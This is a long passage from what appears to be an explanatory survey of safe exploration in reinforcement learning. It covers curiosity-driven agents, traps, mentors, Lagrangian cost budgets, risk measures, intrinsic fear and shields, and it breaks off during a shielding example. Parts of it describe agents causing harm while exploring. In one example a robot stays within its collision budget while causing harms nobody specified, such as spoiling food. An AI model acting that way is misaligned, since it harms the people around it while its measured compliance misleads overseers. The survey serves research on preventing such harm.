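Earlier work on a purely curious agent seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) studied an agent that only maximizes expected information gain, the model for the exploring phases of BayesExp and Inq. They showed that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. As with the one-way door, it does this only if it recognizes the trap in advance and has more to learn elsewhere. They also showed that the agent comes to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, so it can sometimes learn what a fall down the stairs does without falling.

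The 2019 agent, BayesExp and Thompson sampling also did badly in practice when Cohen, Catt and Hutter put them in a 10×10 grid with traps. Each square held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every later step. The agents started with equal odds on each square being empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap, so they had good reason to expect traps. Over 20 runs, these three agents explored until they fell into a trap, while an agent that left its exploring to a trap-avoiding mentor did better. The agents planned only six steps ahead and used approximations, so the experiment illustrates the theorems but doesn't test them.

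### An agent that stops exploring

The Bayes-optimal agent, which picks the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, doesn't have to try everything. It explores only if it expects to gain at least as much reward from exploring as it gives up. Hutter's AIXI is a Bayes-optimal agent whose beliefs cover all computable worlds.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else it gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risky action giving 0 forever, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, counting from 0. It therefore assigns a probability of 1/4 to the risky action giving 1 from the beginning.

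Always taking the safe action is worth 0.5. Trying the risky action once at step 0, and staying with it if it pays, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The first term covers the case where the action gives a reward immediately. In the other case, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to earning 0.5. Since 0.5875 is more than 0.5, a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early in its life.

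Now suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Even on the generous assumption that the next attempt would lead to the maximum reward in all the remaining cases, trying again is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, and further waiting doesn't improve the odds, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving reward at step 150, then for the rest of its life the agent will get half the reward it could have had, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau, who first proved that AIXI falls short in this way, calls this the "good enough effect". His proof refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would be weakly optimal in all computable worlds.

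One of the three researchers had faced the same choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something enormous.

But giving up on asymptotic optimality doesn't make an agent safe. A Bayes-optimal robot that earns 0.5 per step will press a button that it thinks is 51% likely to lead to heaven and 49% likely to lead to hell, because the expected reward of 0.51 is higher. The agent's caution depends entirely on its initial beliefs. Leike shows that if an agent starts out believing that any departure from a routine leads to hell, it will keep to the routine as long as it earns some steady reward. In one of his examples, such an agent predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing.

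In a forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why the researchers didn't recommend Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen replied that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but isn't guaranteed to balance them correctly, because almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some initial beliefs.

### How far the theorems reach

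The theorems don't imply that a robot will be destroyed within its working life, because asymptotic optimality concerns only behavior in the limit of infinite time. A robot could sit still for a thousand years before it starts exploring and still be asymptotically optimal. Real robots also can't meet the theorems' conditions, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds can itself be computable.

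Ordinary agents can still fall into traps, and much sooner. Shaik and Venkataraman tested two methods, R3L and Leave No Trace, that teach an agent to undo its own mistakes. In their task with a region that pulls the robot in, nearly every test run at the hardest setting ended with the robot permanently stuck. When they reduced the pull to 0.8 times the robot's maximum force, none did. The agents got stuck without trying everything, because they had learned to recover only in places where recovery is possible, and that didn't help them in a region they couldn't escape. The agent that learned to speed across the region shows that an agent that can settle for a good route doesn't have to get stuck.

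The proof depends mainly on the requirement that the agent do well in all computable worlds. A reader in the same forum discussion objected that these include worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that people who know better needn't explore so exhaustively. Cohen agreed that an optimal policy exists for the actual world, but argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

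Both points seem right. If the robot's designers rule out every world in which falling downstairs leads to heaven, the lemma no longer gives the robot a reason to fall. A person can likewise try unfamiliar dishes in a restaurant, unsure how they'll taste but confident that none is poisonous. Both require knowing which unknowns are harmless, which an agent can't safely learn by trial and error. An unlabelled valve in a chemical plant is a more realistic version of the red button, because nobody can use general physics to rule out either the benefit or the danger.

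The conclusion also changes if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike calls a world recoverable if following even the worst policy for a time, and then switching to the best one, loses less and less value the later the switch happens. He proved that in such a world, an agent whose expected shortfall goes to zero also has an average regret that goes to zero, provided that its discounting meets some technical conditions. Thorough exploration then leads to good long-run performance rather than a trap. The assumption is stronger than it may seem, because an agent with a constant discount factor never becomes more patient, so the world has to allow faster and faster recovery.

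Resets have a similar effect for the robot, but they do not undo the injury to a person it lands on when it falls down the stairs. The theorem also covers such injuries, so a robot that explores thoroughly would still eventually cause any injury that remained accessible and that it could observe, even with perfect resets.

The remaining option is to get help from someone who already knows what to avoid. Cohen's advice in the discussion was "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted party explore instead. The paper compares this to the way parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

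Later theorems show that such help can work. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with a mentor can avoid causing any unprecedented event, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers choose. The proof relies on an assumption about the worlds the agent considers. Plaut and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent can come close to its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreversible. Both results compare the agent with its mentor rather than with the best possible policy, so they are consistent with the theorems about curiosity. If the mentor never presses the red button, neither guarantee requires the agent to find out what the button does.

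## Can a limit on expected harm restrain a curious agent?

Instead of relying on a mentor, designers can give the agent a budget for harm. They choose the events they want it to avoid, assign a cost to each, and set a limit on the total. This turns the MDP into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has a cost function c alongside the reward and a cost budget d. For a curious agent, the problem is to

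maximize E[ Σ γ^t (r_t + η i_t) ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d

Here r_t and i_t are the task reward and intrinsic reward at step t, and η weights the bonus as before. For the delivery robot, c_t could be 1 whenever the bumper hits somebody and 0 otherwise.

The budget doesn't depend on η, so a more curious agent isn't allowed to do more harm. A fixed penalty subtracted from the reward doesn't protect against this, because a large enough curiosity bonus outweighs it. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training models that control robots, likewise objects that an agent under a fixed penalty may still favour high-reward behaviour that exceeds the cost budget.

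### A penalty that grows with violations

The usual solution is to let the algorithm learn the size of the penalty. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), such "Lagrangian" methods dominate safe reinforcement learning among algorithms that don't learn a model of the world. The agent maximizes

J_r + η J_i − λ (J_c − d)

where J_r, J_i and J_c are the expected totals of task reward, intrinsic reward and cost. The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each round of experience, the algorithm updates it:

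λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c − d))

The multiplier rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under, and α sets how fast.

Suppose that each day the robot chooses between an empty corridor and a crowded kitchen. The robot averages 0.5 collisions a day in the kitchen, and the budget is 0.1. The kitchen also has a noisy TV that gives the robot a bonus of 1 on every visit. Let α be 0.05, start λ at zero, and ignore the task reward and discounting. Each day in the kitchen raises λ by 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.02. The robot keeps choosing the kitchen until the penalty, 0.5λ, reaches the bonus, which takes 100 days and results in about 50 collisions.

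A larger bonus delays this point. The delay is shorter if the bonus shrinks as the number of visits N grows, as a count-based bonus does.

| Bonus for visiting the kitchen | Days before the robot first avoids it | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on every visit | 100 | 50 |
| 10 on every visit | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1/√N | 22 | 11 |
| 10/√N | 100 | 50 |

With the constant bonus of 1, the robot keeps returning to the kitchen after day 100, because each day in the corridor lowers λ by 0.005, which is enough to make the kitchen attractive again. It settles into spending one day in five in the kitchen, which averages exactly 0.1 collisions a day. It meets the budget from then on, but it never offsets the excess collisions from the first 100 days.

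Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier λ is a running sum of past violations, scaled by α. If α is 0.05 and λ has to rise from zero to 2, the robot must first exceed its budget by a total of 40 collisions.

This is a serious problem when harm is irreversible. On the first day λ is zero, so if the robot's first discovery is the stairwell, the penalty takes effect only after the robot has fallen. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (2024) sets CMDP methods aside when the aim is to learn without any violations, because these methods can't produce a safe policy until they have received the constraint signal. Other methods, covered later, are meant to be safe from the start.

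### Why violations continue during training

Designers can shorten the delay by raising α or by reducing the weight of the bonus over time, which Caron and colleagues' formula allows. But the multiplier can also grow too quickly. In simulated driving, *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) found that the rapid growth of λ after violations destabilized the whole learning process.

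Even a moderate multiplier tends to overshoot because it responds to the violations accumulated so far instead of the current one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, linked the resulting swings to violations during training. They added two terms to the multiplier's update, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast the cost is changing.

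Zhang and colleagues developed a method that also estimates and corrects for unexplained drift in the cost. They tested it with four learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. Agents violated the constraint in 55% to 81% of training with the standard multiplier, depending on the algorithm and task, and in 29% to 71% with the new method. That is a clear improvement, but hardly safe exploration in the ordinary sense. The method deliberately permits some early violations. Its target starts at the agent's current cost and tightens gradually towards the budget, partly to leave room for exploration.

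A newer proposal can raise the penalty before the agent exceeds its budget. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the policy is held fixed, the exact solution for λ is zero when the cost is below budget and the maximum allowed value when it is above. They replace this abrupt switch with a smooth response. Their multiplier becomes positive when

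average cost + reward-weighted average cost > d

The second average gives more weight to the episodes with the highest rewards. If a curiosity bonus counted towards those rewards, the penalty would start earlier for an agent whose most interesting episodes were also its most harmful. On HASARD, a set of first-person tasks, the method earned more reward than the human baseline in six of 18 settings while staying within the limits on harm. The agent still has to go through some harmful episodes before it can average the harm they caused.

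Violations also persist because agents underestimate costs. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, but the agent's noisy estimates are 0.8 and 1.2. If it is trying to reduce its cost, it picks the first and expects 0.8. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimation in two standard methods.

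Gao and colleagues have the agent store the unsafe states it has recently visited and add an "intrinsic cost" to any state that resembles them. This cost is the square root of a pseudo-count, so it grows with familiarity, whereas a count-based curiosity bonus shrinks. In four simulated running tasks with a speed limit, the agent stayed within its cost budget throughout training. Adding a constant to every cost estimate worked worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The memory contains only unsafe states the agent has already visited, so Gao and colleagues suggest filling it from existing data in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe experiences is too expensive.

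### Constrained policy optimization and Safety Gym

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and three colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't wait for a multiplier to build up. At each update it considers only policies close to the current one, predicts their rewards and costs, and picks the best policy whose predicted cost fits the budget. The prediction can be wrong, but there is a limit on how wrong. The new policy's cost is at most

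d + √(2φ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where φ is the largest change in policy that the algorithm allows, and ε is the largest effect, in any state, of taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one on expected long-run cost. This guarantee can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, φ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. An agent that incurred a cost of 1 on every step would only reach a discounted total of 100.

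In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for comparing such methods. Packt Hub counted 18 main environments and nine for debugging. Typically, a robot has to reach a goal or press the right button while avoiding hazards, each of which adds to a separate cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the accompanying paper, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gave a more ambitious example, a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Neither a multiplier that starts at zero nor CPO's bound guarantees that an agent can learn without accidents.

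A later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, followed by methods like CPO, which kept rewards close to those of unconstrained agents but sacrificed safety, particularly in complex tasks.

### Exploring under a budget with no task at all

Most of these experiments give the agent a task. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, removed it and asked an agent only to explore widely within a cost budget. Their objective is the entropy of the states that the agent visits, a measure of how evenly it spreads its time:

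maximize H(states visited) subject to E[ Σ c_t ] ≤ d

The sum covers a fixed number of steps and isn't discounted, because discounting would undercount quantities such as the charge an electric vehicle has used. The algorithm estimates entropy from the distances between visited states and adjusts a multiplier after each batch of episodes.

Avoiding a dangerous place need not reduce exploration much. If the delivery robot divides its time equally among eight rooms, its entropy is 3 bits. If it avoids one room and divides its time equally among the other seven, its entropy is still 2.81 bits.

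An agent that maximizes the entropy of its room visits will cause as much expected harm as the limit allows. Suppose one of eight rooms is dangerous, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in the dangerous room counts as 1 unit of harm, with a limit of 10 per episode. Dividing its time evenly among the seven safe rooms gives the agent 2.81 bits of entropy, compared with 3 bits for all eight. Spending 10 steps in the dangerous room raises the entropy to 2.86 bits, which recovers more than a quarter of the loss in 1% of the time. The first visits to a neglected room add the most entropy, so the best policy uses all 10 steps. Unlike count bonuses, which fade over the agent's lifetime, this incentive returns in every episode.

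Yang and Spaan tested their method in five environments, from a simple map with a hazard in the middle to two Safety Gym tasks with 36 and 56 state variables. They ran each experiment ten times and compared three other agents:

- An entropy maximizer with no safety constraint explored very well everywhere but broke the cost limit.
- A constrained agent that maximized the randomness of its actions became safe but explored poorly.
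- A similar agent with an added novelty bonus generally explored more, but it still failed to explore well in the simple map and both Safety Gym tasks.

Only the new method both explored widely and met the constraint. The third agent's results suggest adding a bonus to a constrained learner isn't always enough to make it explore. These results describe the policy at the end of training, though, and training still adjusts the multiplier in response to harm the agent causes along the way.

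Each explorer then guided a student agent learning the two Safety Gym tasks. The unconstrained explorer helped its student earn high rewards quickly, but the student was not noticeably safer than an agent that learned from scratch. The over-cautious explorer kept its student safe, but that student earned less reward than the agent without a guide. The new method's explorer helped its student learn quickly and safely, so some of the exploration that the constraint preserved was useful later in this experiment.

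### When penalties stop exploration

Designers might prefer to start with a high multiplier, so the robot is careful from its first day. In the kitchen example, suppose λ starts at 10 and the bonus is 1. The robot avoids the kitchen, and λ falls by only 0.005 a day, so it takes more than four years to drop below 2. If people stopped using the kitchen in the meantime, the robot wouldn't find out. With a budget of zero, λ could never fall, and a single false report of a collision would raise the penalty permanently.

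*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes how a fixed penalty leads to reckless movement if it is low and discourages exploration if it is high. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows how penalties can come to discourage exploration. An agent had to cross a small island to a goal without stepping into the water, which gave a penalty and ended the episode. After some early accidents, the agent began to rate every square as dangerous, even those far from the water. It stayed near the start, moving back and forth between two or three squares until time ran out. A second agent, which was also given its distance from the water, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

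Real agents rarely receive such information, so Mani and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps separate the agent from the nearest harm. Adding these predictions to CPO raised its success rate in a driving simulator from 9% to 47% and reduced the total harm recorded during training from 2,715 to 1,997. In another task, a simulated hand learning to turn a pen dropped it about 4,800 times instead of 6,700. Better information improved both safety and performance, but the agents still failed thousands of times. The method can also miss traps. Mani and colleagues note that it would rate the start of a long one-way track as safe if the danger was far enough ahead, even though the agent could no longer avoid it.

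False alarms can have the same effect as heavy penalties. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) tested agents in grids crossed by lava, with a reward only at the far corner. One agent's safety check, learned from related tasks, flagged any action rated below average for the current state. Nearly every state has a below-average action, so the check flagged actions even where there was no danger. The agent stayed near the start and earned nothing in any of the three grids.

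The researchers then limited the check to states that resembled known dangers. With this narrower check, the agent explored far more and reached the goal, but it also stepped into the lava more often than the agent that stayed near the start. They ran each test only three times, and the rewards varied widely in two of the grids.

Optimism is another response to excessive caution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that explores as if uncertain actions had high rewards and low costs. A changing weight on cost makes the agent more cautious when it exceeds the limit. This agent found better policies in simulation, but assuming low costs when the harms are still uncertain is risky if the first mistake is permanent.

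### Harms that nobody specified

All these algorithms take the cost function as given. If it counts only collisions, the robot adds no cost by leaving a cold-store door open or unplugging the lift. The measured cost stays within budget and λ never rises, however much food spoils. A better update rule for λ can't fix this, because the cost function doesn't include the harm. Even when the designers do include a catastrophe, a limit on average cost can still allow it if it is rare enough. The next section discusses this problem.

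Curiosity makes such omissions more likely to matter. Designers specify harms for the situations they can foresee. A robot that only delivers parcels may never touch the cold store, but a curious one probably will.

A limit on a named harm works only if the agent can detect that harm. A bumper, for example, registers a collision but not a person who trips while stepping out of the way. Mani and colleagues assume that the agent can recognize unsafe states from a cost signal or the end of an episode, but acknowledge that real harm involves nuances that most methods miss. Gao and colleagues note that their simulators give exact costs, while real measurements may be noisy.

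*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers the cost function from people's preferences, so designers don't have to write it by hand, and then trains the agent with a standard Lagrangian method. This could capture harms that people recognize but find hard to define. However, people can't object to a consequence they don't notice in the examples they compare, and nobody has examples of what the robot will do in a room it has never entered.

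A cost on everything unfamiliar would cover some of these unforeseen harms, but it would penalize the very thing that the curiosity bonus rewards.

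## What changes when the agent avoids uncertainty instead of seeking it?

A policy can stay within a budget on average cost and still be occasionally disastrous. Suppose the delivery robot uses a steep ramp to reach the loading bay. On 98% of trips the cost is 0, but on the other 2% the robot topples onto somebody, which the designers count as a cost of 1,000. The average cost is 20 per trip, within a budget of 25.

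The average spreads the accidents over all the uneventful trips. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead takes the mean of the worst few per cent of outcomes. Among the worst 5% of trips, two in five have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the CVaR is 400 and the ramp exceeds the same budget.

### Ways to measure risk

CVaR is one of several risk-sensitive objectives, which judge a policy by the spread of its outcomes as well as their average. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists worst-case rewards, exponentiated costs and limits on variance among the existing approaches to safe exploration. The exponential measure is

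(1/β) log E[ exp(βC) ]

where C is the cost and β sets how heavily large costs count. The table compares the ramp with a slow detour that always costs 24.

| Measure of cost | Ramp | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 24 |
| Mean plus 0.01 × variance | 216 | 24 |
| Mean of the worst 5% (CVaR) | 400 | 24 |
| Exponential, with β = 0.01 | 609 | 24 |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 24 |

Only the mean favours the ramp, but the other measures have weaknesses too. The worst case ignores probability, so a robot that could conceivably hurt someone in any room might never leave its charger. A variance penalty on rewards penalises a policy for sometimes doing much better than usual. The exponential measure depends heavily on β, and with β = 0.001 the ramp scores only 34. CVaR can give too little weight to very rare accidents. If the robot toppled on one trip in 1,000, the mean of the worst 5% would be 20,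 and the ramp would pass again.

The robot also has to know how often accidents happen. After 50 trips down the ramp, there is a 36% chance that it hasn't had one yet. Every measure in the ramp's column would then be zero if calculated from the robot's own records.

Designers can apply worst-case reasoning to the agent's beliefs instead of its records. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent maximizes its expected reward under the least favourable world-model in a set, and a larger set makes it more cautious.

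### Intrinsic fear

An agent that has already had accidents may not keep avoiding them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action. Once such an agent stops having accidents, they disappear from its recent training data, and its estimates can then drift until it returns to the danger.

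Intrinsic fear, a method first proposed in 2016, adds a second network that estimates the probability F(s) of a catastrophe within a few steps of state s. The network trains on equal numbers of safe states and states that came shortly before a catastrophe, drawn from two separate stores, so dangerous states stay in the training data however rare they become. When the agent learns the value of an action that leads to s, it subtracts λF(s), where λ is the "fear factor".

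The researchers tested intrinsic fear on a simulated hill where the reward rose with height, but going over the edge ended the episode. An ordinary agent quickly learned to turn back in time, but with further training it began always walking uphill and fell off. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing task, a warning five steps ahead came too late to correct course, so the researchers extended it to 20 steps. Results in Atari games were more mixed. The agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than the ordinary one in both Asteroids and Seaquest, but in Seaquest it died about as often.

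The penalty introduces a bias because it changes what the agent maximizes. Lipton and colleagues proved that, if the fear model is accurate and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's average reward is at most λε below the best possible, where ε is the probability that an agent following the best policy is in the danger zone. If ε is 0.01 and λ is 0.5, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With the same ε and λ = 40, the value they used on the hill, the bound is 0.4, a much weaker guarantee. The bias could be large for their imagined robot barber, which earns more for a closer shave until it cuts the customer.

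Intrinsic fear also needs catastrophes to learn from, so it can't prevent the first one.

### Subtracting the novelty bonus

Designers can penalize unfamiliar situations without waiting for an accident. Curious agents already calculate how unfamiliar a situation is and add this to their reward as a bonus, so designers can turn the bonus into a penalty by subtracting it instead.

Random network distillation, the method Burda and colleagues used in Montezuma's Revenge, provides one such signal. For an image x, it is the error that a predictor network f̂ makes in reproducing the output of a fixed random target network f:

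‖ f̂(x) − f(x) ‖²

The researchers used handwritten digits to check that this error tracks novelty. They trained the predictor on zeros mixed with one other digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as they included more examples of the digit in training.

A prediction can also fail for reasons unrelated to novelty. The target may be random, the model may be too simple or lack information, or training may not find the best predictor. Random network distillation addresses the noisy-TV problem by avoiding the first two causes. Its target network f always gives the same output for the same image, and the designers can choose a predictor capable of matching it.

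*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out two drawbacks of the method. It depends on how the designers initialize the random network, and its signal eventually disappears as the predictor learns to generalize. When the signal disappears, an agent that received it as a bonus stops exploring too early, while one that received it as a penalty stops being cautious about things it has never seen.

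*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses the penalty to choose among a language model's answers. In the standard procedure, the model writes N answers to a question, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. As N grows, accuracy first rises and then falls, because a larger set is more likely to include an odd answer that scores well but is wrong.

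The researchers replaced the random target with the reward model's own internal features. They then trained a small predictor to reproduce those features on ordinary answers to grade-school maths problems. The program now returns the answer with the highest value of

score − λ × prediction error

The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on three sets of questions when the program chose among 512 answers. The predictor had trained only on problems like those in the first set.

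| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking answer. A random target, as in the original method, worked much worse. In a separate comparison on grade-school maths, the random target reached at most 74.9% with 512 answers, while the reward model's features reached 81.0%.

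The penalty measures how typical an answer is, not whether it is correct. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think it probably dropped because it ignored the required format. A correct answer in an unusual form could drop just as far.

The experiments cover one small model and questions with checkable answers. The researchers expect the method to carry over to safety tasks, but they didn't test that. We can also learn little about exploration from the results, because the predictor stops training before the test begins. Rejecting an unfamiliar answer therefore has no effect on what the system learns later, whereas it would for an agent that learns from its own experience.

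### Why avoidance can become permanent

Suppose the robot's usual corridor is worth 0.5 per trip, and the robot has used it so often that it is no longer uncertain of that value. It has also tried a passage behind the kitchen once, and that trip was worth 0.8. If the robot subtracts 0.5/√N from each estimate, where N is the number of trips, the passage scores 0.3. Three trips worth 0.8 each would raise the score to 0.51, and the robot would use the passage from then on. But it never makes the second trip, because 0.3 is less than the corridor's 0.5, so the passage's score never changes.

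With a bonus of the same size, the passage would score 1.3 and the robot would go back to it. If the robot then found that the passage was worse than it looked, it would return to the corridor. Acting on an optimistic mistake gives an agent the data to correct it, whereas a pessimistic mistake keeps the agent away from those data. This advantage of optimism disappears if the robot can't come back from the passage.

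*The Irrational Machine* (2025) calls the pessimistic version "exploration paralysis". It describes a 7-by-4 grid with a safe, mapped area on the left and the agent's goal somewhere in the unmapped area on the right. If the penalty on uncertainty is slightly too high, the agent keeps replanning within the mapped area and never crosses over, however urgent its need to explore becomes. The same hesitation is sensible if the unmapped area contains credible threats. The agent behaves the same way and collects the same data in both cases.

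Planning ahead can help. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which applies risk aversion to uncertainty about how the world works, notes that the best policy must account for expected information gain. A robot that accounted for it might accept two more trips through the passage for the sake of all the later ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would still refuse. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that pessimism discourages exploration, which is why their agent can defer to a mentor.

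### Treating randomness and ignorance differently

A penalty on aleatoric risk, which comes from randomness in the world, doesn't have this effect once the agent knows the odds. Suppose the loading bay has two ramps. The old one is worn, and the robot topples on a random 2% of trips. The new one is untested, and the robot believes there is a 2% chance that it is so steep that the robot will topple every time.

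On the next trip, the two ramps have the same odds of an accident and the same CVaR, 400. But the robot learns from one trip whether the new ramp is safe, while the old ramp is equally risky every time. Over 100 trips, the robot has an 87% chance of at least one accident on the old ramp and still a 2% chance on the new one.

If the robot has already measured the old ramp's 2% risk, it loses no useful knowledge by avoiding the ramp, since more trips wouldn't make it safer. But if it had an accident on its first trip, it might overestimate the risk and never go back to correct the estimate. A penalty on randomness can therefore also cause lasting avoidance when data are scarce.

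Penalizing both kinds of uncertainty makes sense if the agent can't collect more data anyway. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) does this with a single CVaR objective for agents that learn from a fixed set of records. For an agent that gathers its own data, designers can give the two kinds opposite signs:

score = expected reward + η × epistemic uncertainty − λ × aleatoric uncertainty

*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) supports this division, treating epistemic uncertainty as useful for exploration and aleatoric uncertainty as relevant when risk matters. It also warns that the variance of an agent's predicted outcomes, a common measure of randomness, mixes the two in unfamiliar situations. In *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration* (2024), Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis argue that adding the two kinds of uncertainty together leads to excessive risk-taking,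 and they propose a joint estimate instead.

With a large enough η, the robot avoids the old ramp and tries the new one, accepting a 2% risk once. That seems reasonable if the worst result is a broken wheel. But if someone could die, separating the two kinds of uncertainty brings back the original problem, because an agent's uncertainty about a trap it has never seen is epistemic. Other designs, covered later, are pessimistic only about costs and keep the curiosity bonus for everything else.

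### Changing the level of caution over time

Designers can also vary the agent's caution as it learns, and two methods from 2026 do so in opposite directions.

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) make each policy update pessimistic. Before an update, their algorithm looks for a slightly different policy that would do worse, and calculates the update from that policy. This gives more weight to rare actions with bad results and less to rare actions with good results. In the simplified case they analyse, if an action is three standard deviations from the agent's usual one, a bad result counts about 30% more than it normally would, and a good result about 24% less.

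Adding this step to several constrained learning methods improved safety, reward or both on each of four simulated tasks. In two tasks where robots had to run without falling, it also made the least safe episodes safer. The basic version always searches the same distance from the current policy, which amounts to growing pessimism because a policy that far away becomes less plausible as the agent gathers data. A version that held pessimism constant also beat the original methods.

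Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, start with caution and relax it. Their agent holds a probability distribution over how the world might work, which gives a range of possible values for each action. It then plans with one chosen quantile α of that range. Once it has plenty of data, this changes its estimate by an average of about

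z × σ / √n

where n is the number of times it has tried the action and σ is the spread in value of the states that might follow. The number z is −1.28 if α is 0.1, zero if α is 0.5 and 1.28 if α is 0.9. This has the same form as the count bonus β/√N, except that β can now be negative.

The test environment for the method was a chain of ten states with a tiny reward at the start and a goal at the other end. Agents with α fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 all stayed near the start. An agent whose α rose over time spent much more time near the far end and had lower regret than one that used Thompson sampling.

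In a second test, a shortcut across a frozen lake led to a hole 70% or 90% of the time. The agent with the rising α again did better than Thompson sampling. Among the fixed levels, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but the more cautious 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3. An agent that fell into a hole could still get out, with a 20% chance at each step, which took five steps on average.

Song and colleagues distinguish their work from safe exploration because they address the risk of acting on poor estimates, not dangers in the environment itself. They prove that regret grows only with the square root of time, apart from logarithmic factors. But they measure regret from the agent's current state, so a robot stuck at the bottom of the stairwell would add none.

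The schedule also raises α sooner for actions the agent has tried less often than average, whether or not it has learned anything new about them. At the hundredth update, with the schedule's sensitivity set to 1, α is about 0.47 for an action with an average number of tries and 0.95 for one with a tenth as many. If the robot has carefully avoided the stairwell, steps towards it will be among the first actions to earn a bonus.

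## What happens to learning when a filter blocks dangerous or irreversible actions?

A large enough curiosity bonus can outweigh a penalty. A shield instead checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that it classes as unsafe, however much the agent expects to gain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on enforcing safety rules in running systems.

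### A shield for the stairwell

Designers build the shield before learning starts. They need a simplified model of the environment, which can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as where the parcels are going. It doesn't need probabilities, but it has to include everything that could happen. They also need a safety rule, which they write in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events unfold over time. For the delivery robot near the stairwell, the rule could be

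G (row > 0)

where G means "always" and row 0 is the drop. Temporal logic can also express rules about sequences, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

Suppose the landing is a grid five rows deep, with row 5 against the back wall and row 1 beside the stairs. At each step the robot moves one square towards the stairs, away from them or sideways. The floor slopes, so the robot may then slide towards the stairs, by up to one row if it began the step in rows 3 to 5 and by up to two if it began on the polished tiles of rows 1 and 2.

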